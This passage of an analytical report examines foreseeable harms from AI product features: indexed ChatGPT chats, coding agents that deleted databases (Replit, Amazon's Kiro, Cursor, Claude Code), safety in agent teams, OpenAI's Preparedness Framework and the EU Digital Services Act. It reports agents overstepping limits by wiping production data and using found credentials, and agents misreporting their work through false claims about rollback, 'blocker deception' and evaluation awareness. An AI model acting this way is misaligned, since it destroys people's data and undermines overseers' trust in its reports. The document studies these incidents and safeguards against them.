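Someone who fakes a picture of a reactor to deceive people is misusing the tool, but Google could have foreseen that misuse. Harm can also happen by accident, such as when a user adds a reactor as a joke and a friend forwards the screenshot to people who take it seriously. Van Ess's picture proves that the tool could make such an image, but not that anyone believed one.

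Google needed to ask what people would assume when they saw one of these pictures outside the app. The answer is in its own statement, and Google had known long before July 2026 how much people trusted its maps.

### Is quick withdrawal enough?

No company can foresee everything, and a long review of every button would delay many harmless features. A feature withdrawn after one or three days also affects far fewer people than one that lasts a year. For some faults, launching and watching closely is a good policy. If a new menu confuses people, the company can restore the old one with little lasting harm.

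This defence is weaker for ChatGPT's search option, which OpenAI called a "short-lived experiment". Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compares archived versions of OpenAI's help page. On 26 April 2025, the page said search engines did not index shared links. By 28 April, it said users could turn indexing on. The option therefore seems to have lasted about three months, and OpenAI acted quickly only after journalists found the chats.

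Suppose the nearly 100,000 chats in the larger collection became searchable at a steady rate over those 94 days, or about 1,000 a day. If OpenAI had withdrawn the option after three days, as Meta did with its Instagram feature, about 3,000 chats would have become searchable. That would have been much better, but it would not have helped anyone whose chat someone else had already obtained.

Quick withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Journalists, a union and researchers drew attention to these features, and each had something striking to show. The company gets no such signal when a person's face appears in a stranger's private collection of pictures. In Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, criticised companies for trying features on the public and waiting to see whether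 anybody complains.

So quick withdrawal seems adequate only when the harm is easy to notice and the company can reverse it. A company can sometimes change a feature to make its harm reversible. For example, OpenAI could have waited a week before letting search engines index a chat, blocked web archives during that time, and sent the user a message with a button to cancel. Few people who wanted their chat to appear in Google would have minded the wait.

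## Coding agents that deleted data or caused outages

Coding agents routinely run commands that can erase a customer's files, and a company can't undo the loss by withdrawing the feature that caused it. A developer describes a task in plain language, and the agent reads the project's files, writes code, runs it and decides what to do next, often with nobody watching.

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker. Suppose a developer asks one to "clear out the old test records". The agent has passwords for both the test database and the production database, which customers depend on. "Old" could mean last year's records or everything before today. The agent concludes that it is working in the test database, but a settings file points to production. It runs a command that permanently erases the records (in STPA's terms, an unsafe control action), without the developer having to confirm.

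The ambiguous instruction made this accident worse, but the loss depended on broad permissions, a wrong belief about the environment, an irreversible action and the lack of a confirmation step. Changing any one of these four would probably have prevented the loss. Only the wrong belief is mainly the model's fault, so a company can do a lot about the other three without waiting for a better model.

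### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit is an online platform where people build software with an agent's help. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. The available accounts suggest the following chain of events:

1. The agent was working in development, where programmers try out changes, but it could also alter the production database.
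2. After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to "freeze" the code, as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". These rules were only text, and Replit's software did not enforce them.
3. The agent ran a command that wiped the production database.
4. The command took effect without Lemkin's approval.
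5. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. That was wrong, and he recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported.

"Freeze" may have been slightly ambiguous, since it usually refers to code and not data, but the instruction to show every change was clear.

The third step is the hardest to explain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it is true, and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

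Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separation is the most valuable of these changes because it protects production data even when the agent ignores an instruction. The planning mode would likewise block changes to live code instead of relying on the agent to follow a written request.

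According to a description quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, Replit's rollback feature undoes database changes, edits by the user or the AI, and the conversation with the agent. A customer who uses it to recover from a deletion may therefore lose good work as well.

None of these changes would stop an agent from giving false information about recovery. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad said Replit had backups. A clear restore button outside the agent's chat might therefore have spared Lemkin much of the alarm.

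### Amazon's dispute over the cause of an interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, later reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. *The Standard*, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarised the report.

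Amazon replied that a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) caused the interruption, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem.

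Amazon is right that permissions were one of the causes. They allowed the agent to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did. Most engineers with the same permissions would surely hesitate before deleting a live system to change it. If Kiro normally asks for authorisation, either somebody approved the deletion, which would be a failure of review, or somebody had changed the default, which would be a failure of configuration.

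The argument over blame matters less for prevention than it seems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which should help whether an engineer or an agent makes the mistake.

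Amazon and the *Financial Times* also disagree about the number of accidents. The newspaper reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption closely. A target like that encourages engineers to use the agent even for jobs where they might otherwise be more careful.

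### Accidents in 2026

Some of the accidents reported in 2026 did more lasting damage than Replit's because the backups failed too. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for a start-up called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes on a developers' blog that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, gives the same time. The agent didn't need anyone to give it access to the database deliberately, because the key was in code it could read.

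In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a person who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the computer, so a program that empties it can erase files in that other location.

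An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that two OpenAI test models breached Hugging Face's systems. That case raises a different concern because an outside company bore the consequences of someone else's test.

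Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Estimating how risky agents are would also require knowing how many tasks they completed safely.

### Blast radius and how to reduce it

Engineers use *blast radius* to mean how much a single action can affect. The blast radius is small if an agent can change only one test file, and very large if it has a key to a company's live database and backups. The table shows four ways to interrupt an accident and how each slows the work.

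| Safeguard | How it breaks the chain | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions that a task needs | The system refuses the harmful command | Somebody has to set the permissions, and the agent stops when it needs another one |
| Separate test environment | The mistake destroys only a copy | The team has to maintain the copy and move finished changes to production |
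| Backups | The company can restore what it lost | Normal work hardly slows down, but restoring takes time and loses recent changes |
| Approval step | A person can reject the command before it runs | The agent waits for a reply |

Each safeguard depends on details that are easy to get wrong. In the Claude Opus 5 accident, a test environment was little help because the agent confused it with production. An agent working on a test copy should have no password for production, so that the same confusion produces only an error message. Backups should require a separate key, or an agent that reaches the database can delete them too.

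Approval takes more time than any other safeguard if a company requires it for every command. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and a developer spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes. Reviewing only four irreversible commands would take two minutes, and the developer would be more likely to read them. But the software has to recognise which commands are irreversible, and emptying a junction (a link to another folder) can look like routine tidying.

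Several imperfect safeguards can work well together. Suppose permissions let through 20% of an agent's destructive mistakes, a reviewer approves 30% of those, and backups fail in 10% of the cases that get past both. If the safeguards fail independently, only 0.6% of the mistakes (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1) would cause a permanent loss. If the key that lets a command through also lets it destroy the backups, that rises to 6%.

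Most companies should probably start with separate passwords and protected backups, which hardly slow down the agent once they are in place, and require approval only for actions they can't reverse.

### Fewer improper actions, but more omissions

Better models can also reduce these accidents. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or gaining excessive access, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. In November, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.

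But an agent can cause an accident without doing anything destructive itself, by leaving obstacles out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", and the new models are more prone to it. Suppose an agent has to move a database to a new server and check the result against a backup. The backup file is missing, so the agent skips the check and reports that the move is complete. The developer relies on that report and deletes the old database, which can't be undone.

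Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that the model was "twice as likely" to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but does not say what the model was compared with. A rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%. Companies that run the model outside Codex may need their own version of the instructions OpenAI added there.

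The workplace tests may also overstate the improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The drop in improper actions is still good news, but it doesn't justify giving the agent broader permissions.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. The basic team had one manager and eight coders, who could not message each other. The study used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

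In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The task was deliberately impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how much of one goal to give up for the other.

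Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation, meaning that each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. It fell to 4 points when the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, which therefore statistically explain 84% of the advantage.

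The researchers only observed these behaviours, so that figure does not prove cause. They also used another Claude model to label the behaviours, after telling it the outcome of each run. This could have influenced the labels, although the model had to support each one with a quotation.

The experiments with different team designs are more convincing, because the researchers controlled what differed between the teams. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program increased the share of sepsis cases caught, by 26 percentage points over the basic team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems.

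The results varied by task. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gaps less clearly on this task. A company can't assume that a team of agents that does well on one task will be safe on another. The study covered only Claude models, and it tested how agents chose between conflicting goals, not whether they deleted data by mistake.

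Still, the same pattern could easily cause a deletion if one agent cleared a database on the assumption that another had checked the backup. Telling every agent to fix whatever it notices would create a new risk, because agents that go beyond their tasks can also cause harm. A single safety lead avoids some of this confusion, but in the experiment the lead could change any file in the shared workspace, so its mistakes could do widespread damage. A safer version might let the lead read and test everything and block a release, but not delete anything. Nobody has tested that version in this study's setting.

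### The same flaw in many companies

Each deletion described so far affected one customer or company. Much larger accidents are possible because many companies use the same few models, often in the same coding tools and with the same default settings. Thousands of companies can therefore have the same flaw, and their failures may be *correlated*, meaning they tend to happen together.

If 1,000 companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a database on any given day, one company loses a database each day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is only about one in nine million. If instead all the risk comes from one shared flaw that something triggers everywhere on one day in 1,000, the average is still one loss a day, but all 1,000 companies lose their databases on the same day. Recovery specialists could not help them all, and customers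 might find alternative suppliers down too.

An ordinary software update could trigger such an incident. A model update might change how agents interpret a common command, or a new version of a popular software library might print a misleading error message that leads agents to delete a folder and start again.

In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. The comparison with coding agents is imperfect, because those services depended on the same cloud provider, while agents in different companies work separately. The agents have different files and start at different times, and their output is partly random. A shared flaw would therefore more often cause scattered accidents than a simultaneous disaster. Such accidents are easier to recover from but harder to recognise as one problem, since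 each company may blame its own settings.

Using a second agent to approve the first one's commands may not help much if both run on the same model, because they may misread the situation in the same way. A model from another developer would probably make fewer of the same mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this, since every team in their study used a single model.

An AI developer's release of a model update can itself cause harm across a huge number of systems. Releasing the update in stages reduces the scale of that potential harm. Companies can also use limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement, which would still work if every agent made the same mistake on the same day. For example, a database could require a person's approval to erase more than a set number of records, or keep deleted records for a week before erasing them.

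## Which harms OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks

An AI developer can't prepare equally for harms as different as a lost database, a user's loneliness and an engineered pandemic, so it needs a way to decide which get its most careful attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rule for deciding. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

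### How OpenAI chooses what to track

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A faulty agent that cost 500,000 people $10,000 each would cause $5 billion in losses, far below the economic threshold.

OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning something a model is able to do, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

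1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests of the model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. *Net new*: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure can prevent it.

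OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI writes a threat model for each area and sets two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

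When OpenAI tracks a risk, staff test each covered model for it and report on the model's capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, they write a second report on the safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. The group therefore can't block a launch, but OpenAI has to keep a record of the group's reasoning.

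OpenAI also studies five areas that it doesn't yet track, including nuclear threats and models that deliberately do badly on tests. None of them concerns slow effects on users.

### Emotional reliance and the five criteria

Emotional reliance probably meets the first criterion. The advisers who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode described how users could become attached to ChatGPT, then isolated, and then get bad help in a crisis. For this harm to be severe in OpenAI's sense, it would have to happen to thousands of people, which is possible with hundreds of millions of users.

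Emotional reliance is less likely to meet the second criterion. A developer can measure how common it is after release, but OpenAI asks for tests of a capability, and reliance depends on the model's habits, the user's circumstances and weeks of conversation. More warmth isn't always worse, either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderate warmth produced the most attachment. Even OpenAI's replay of old conversations failed to predict that GPT-5.4 would give more replies encouraging reliance.

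Testing the model's tendencies might work better than testing its capabilities. OpenAI already considers a model's "propensity" as well as its ability in two of the areas it studies but does not track.

Nobody knows whether reliance meets the severity criterion. Roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment. If that attachment gravely harmed one in 600 of them, that would be 2,000 people. Nobody has measured the actual share, and the randomised trials found average effects close to zero. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether thousands of separate injuries over several years would count the same as thousands in one disaster.

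Whether emotional reliance is a net new harm depends on how one describes it. People came to depend on television, gambling and even companion chatbots well before 2021. But OpenAI's criterion takes scale and cost into account, and emotional reliance meets it on that reading, because in 2021 no company could give hundreds of millions of people a fluent companion for almost nothing.

Emotional reliance most clearly fails the last criterion. It develops over weeks or months, and a company can retrain the model, add break reminders or withdraw a feature. A suicide is irreversible, but the company can still protect other users in the same position. Since a risk has to meet all five criteria, failing this one is enough to keep emotional reliance off the list.

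The last criterion makes sense because a company can learn from a slow harm and correct it, while the first engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned from it. But a harm counts as "remediable" if a remedy exists, even if nobody is looking for the harm or willing to use the remedy. OpenAI, for example, took months to introduce break reminders.

An accident with coding agents could instead fail to qualify because the losses are too small. If a shared flaw made 1,000 companies lose their databases on the same day, the damage would be immediate, and permanent for those without backups. But the companies would have to lose an average of $200 million each for the total to reach $200 billion.

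### Why persuasion came off the list

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. Its Critical level, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because, it said, persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm and many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists where the company would deal with persuasion instead:

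- the Model Spec, which prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views;
- restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying;
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion).

OpenAI added that it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. The framework mentions emotional well-being only here, in a passage about what it leaves out.

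The measures that replaced the framework's persuasion category mostly address people who try to persuade others about politics. They would do little for a user whose chatbot kept agreeing that quitting a job was a good idea. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy covers that case, but the GPT-4o update soon showed that OpenAI may still launch a model that breaks a rule if it doesn't test for violations.

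Mowshowitz objects that society could not deal with a model that can persuade almost anyone, and that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He seems right about the extreme case. He accepts that other OpenAI teams and society at large should handle some of the risk from milder persuasion.

### Manipulation returns in a second framework

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* that May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies the same four, so OpenAI probably brought the subject back because of the code and not because it had changed its mind about persuasion.

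OpenAI still treats manipulation differently from the other three harms. It estimates how likely and how severe those three are and sorts models into tiers for each, but it has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, where the evidence may be a pattern across many accounts that no test of a single model would reveal. But monitoring only starts to help after people have been exposed to the harm.

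Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result.

Neither Google DeepMind's definition nor OpenAI's fits accidents well. Google DeepMind's concerns misuse. OpenAI's concerns the "strategic distortion of human behavior", language close to that of the EU code, and its examples are election interference and coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that flatters people because training rewarded flattery may distort their behaviour just as much without anyone having planned it.

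OpenAI's second framework also has much lower thresholds. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from "a single incident". That wording may exclude harm that builds up slowly. If 60 people who depended on the same chatbot feature died by suicide over a year, few people would call their deaths a single incident. But the definition gives these figures as examples of severe harm, so OpenAI could choose to include other harms.

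### Where an accident fits

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans safeguards for two of the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, which are a malicious user exploiting it and a misaligned model causing the harm by itself. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or giving access only to trusted customers. It can guard against misalignment by showing that the model has good values, follows instructions, can't act alone, lacks the access to do damage, or works under effective supervision.

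The deluded user of the memory feature fits neither case well. The user is sincere, so checks for malicious customers find nothing, and the chatbot isn't pursuing a goal of its own. Its habit of agreeing could count as misalignment, and Shah and colleagues would call it that if the habit came from a bias learnt in training. OpenAI's idea of good values is broad enough to cover the habit, since it includes avoiding harmful actions in new situations. But OpenAI requires these safeguards only for severe risks in the areas it tracks.

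The framework fits coding agents better. OpenAI lists limited credentials, isolated environments and human approval as possible safeguards against a misaligned model, and they work equally well against a confused one. OpenAI also suggests training models to follow even vague instructions correctly, which would help with a request to "clear out the old test records".

A feature launch can bring an existing model under the framework. OpenAI gives "significant new features" as an example of a change that could outdate its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards. But switching on memory for everyone would hardly affect a report on biological weapons, so it would probably not lead to a new review. The framework covers small model updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. The GPT-4o update changed the model's personality, and nothing suggests that it made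 the model much more capable.

Even when the framework covers a model, OpenAI tests how much a determined attacker could get out of it, using the most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses. To predict an accident, testers would need the version that customers receive, with its ordinary settings and defaults.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers accidents a little more broadly, because its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes "attacks or accidents". That could cover a well-meaning scientist who follows a model's faulty laboratory instructions and releases a dangerous virus, but only if the harm were catastrophic.

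### Should the list be longer?

OpenAI argues for a short list on the grounds that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. But on most days nothing reminds anyone of that risk, while complaints about the chatbot's manner arrive constantly. A committee that handled both could easily spend most of its time on the complaints.

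A short list also makes it easier to attach serious consequences to each item, since a company would be unlikely to pause development over each of fifty tracked harms. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A wider pause followed later that month, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

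Adding a harm to the list wouldn't guarantee much either. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the first, but thought it wasn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

The case for tracking more harms is that people are already suffering the ones the framework excludes. OpenAI points out that its other safety work addresses many risks below the severe level. Since 2025, that work has grown to include tests for emotional reliance and a promise to block launches over problems with a model's personality. But OpenAI has not published a level of emotional reliance that would stop a release. When its council unanimously opposed adult mode, no published rule required the company to write down why it planned to go ahead.

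A separate set of rules for common harms seems better than adding them to the existing list. Its thresholds could depend on prevalence instead of deaths. For example, OpenAI could promise to pause a staged rollout if replies that encourage emotional reliance became 25% more common than with the old model, and to publish its reasons if it continued anyway. GPT-5.4 would have exceeded that limit, since the rate of such replies more than doubled. The company would have to choose its measures carefully, because teams will find ways to satisfy a bad one. Separate rules would also let people who understand loneliness or privacy judge those harms, while experts on pathogens continued to work on theirs.

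### The head of preparedness and the disputed team

In December 2025, OpenAI seemed ready to include mental health in its preparedness work. Altman announced that the company was hiring a head of preparedness, and Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* quotes him as saying that the potential effect of models on mental health was "something we saw a preview of in 2025". *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the company advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus equity. The previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved to a role related to AI reasoning in 2024.

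The listing described a narrower job. According to Capacity, a technology news site, the new head would lead the framework for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Altman may have been describing the company's problems in general. Someone else was already responsible for mental health. A month earlier, Paoli (2025) had reported in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* that Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, was leading that work.

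Another job posting, OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, describes the team as concerned with threats that "could scale to an extreme level of severity". It mentions misuse safeguards, alignment tools and security, but not harm to ordinary users from a product that works as designed.

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Their disagreement may be partly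 about whether people spread across other teams still count as a team.

For accidental harm, the new arrangement may matter more than its name. The three areas OpenAI listed are the same three the framework tracks. Constantin argues that no single team now has a view of all the risks. If so, a risk outside every specialist's area is more likely to go unnoticed, although Jain could still assign someone to it.

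### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems and Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the revision a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023, though OpenAI had already changed the list of tracked risks in 2025.

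The planned approach is broader mainly because it covers more of a model's development. OpenAI wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security together from training to release, and to better account for the environments future models will work in. Better monitoring and tighter permissions could prevent some accidents with agents. The announcement doesn't mention emotional reliance, mental health or other slow harm to users.

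In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. It then released Astra with stronger safeguards but without the general update, which it does not appear to have published by early December 2026.

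OpenAI has continued to publish other safety documents. Its *Safety* page lists an updated Model Spec dated 29 October and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers dated 30 October. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles risk from training to public release. The heading of its part on public release names two dangers, misuse and misalignment.

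## Legal duties to foresee harm from a feature

OpenAI chose which harms its *Preparedness Framework* would track. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lists the kinds of risk that the largest online services must assess every year and before some launches, including harm to mental well-being. The United States has no general duty like this for chatbots and relies mostly on lawsuits after people have been harmed.

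### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company.

Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the company has to assess "systemic risks" from the design of its service, from the way it functions and from the way people use it. The EU's board of national regulators takes this to mean large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content, according to Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The assessment has to cover four groups of risk:

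- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm involving gender-based violence, public health, minors, or a person's physical and mental well-being.

For all but the first group, the company must consider "actual or foreseeable" effects, whether or not it intended them. Emotional reliance and sycophancy could both fall into the last group.

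The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. The introduction to the law, in the text published by the Council of the EU, suggests asking how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Asking those questions would have shown OpenAI the problem with its "discoverable" chats.

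Article 35 requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. It might redesign the feature, test its algorithms, verify ages or label realistic fake images. The company must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

For the memory feature, a company would have to write down that the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion over repeated conversations, estimate how likely and how serious that is, and explain what it will do about the risk.

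The DSA doesn't define "critical", which weakens the duty, and the company is the first to judge whether a feature qualifies. Even if the duty had applied to ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI could have sincerely decided that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o needed no prior assessment, because it expected the update to be subtle. The duty therefore works best for features that already look dangerous, such as adult mode, which would surely have needed an assessment.

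### TikTok Lite's rewards

In April 2024, the Commission first enforced the duty to assess risks before launch. TikTok had just released TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its video app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission feared this would be addictive, especially for children who got past the age check.

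On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards across the EU. TikTok replied that the scheme excluded under-18s and had a daily limit on paid viewing, but it suspended the scheme two days later. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch a similar scheme to get around the withdrawal.

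The proceedings took 105 days, probably in large part because the Commission could start from a missing document and didn't have to prove that the rewards had addicted anyone. But this also means nobody found out whether the rewards were harmful. The commitments ended the case without a formal finding that TikTok had broken the law.

It must have helped that TikTok could drop a small scheme in two countries without losing much. The European Commission opened a case over TikTok's main video feed in February 2024 but did not reach a preliminary finding on the feed's "rabbit hole effect" until November 2026. It announced that finding in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

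An AI company could easily offer rewards like TikTok Lite's, such as free credits for talking to a companion chatbot every day. In February 2026, the Commission also began investigating whether rewards on the shopping site Shein have addictive effects, Pingen reports.

### Grok's image editing

Since 2024, the social network X has offered Grok for generating text and images and for adding context to posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

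On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X. In its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised". One question is whether X wrote a risk assessment for Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them.

The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months later, and the Commission does not appear to have published a decision.

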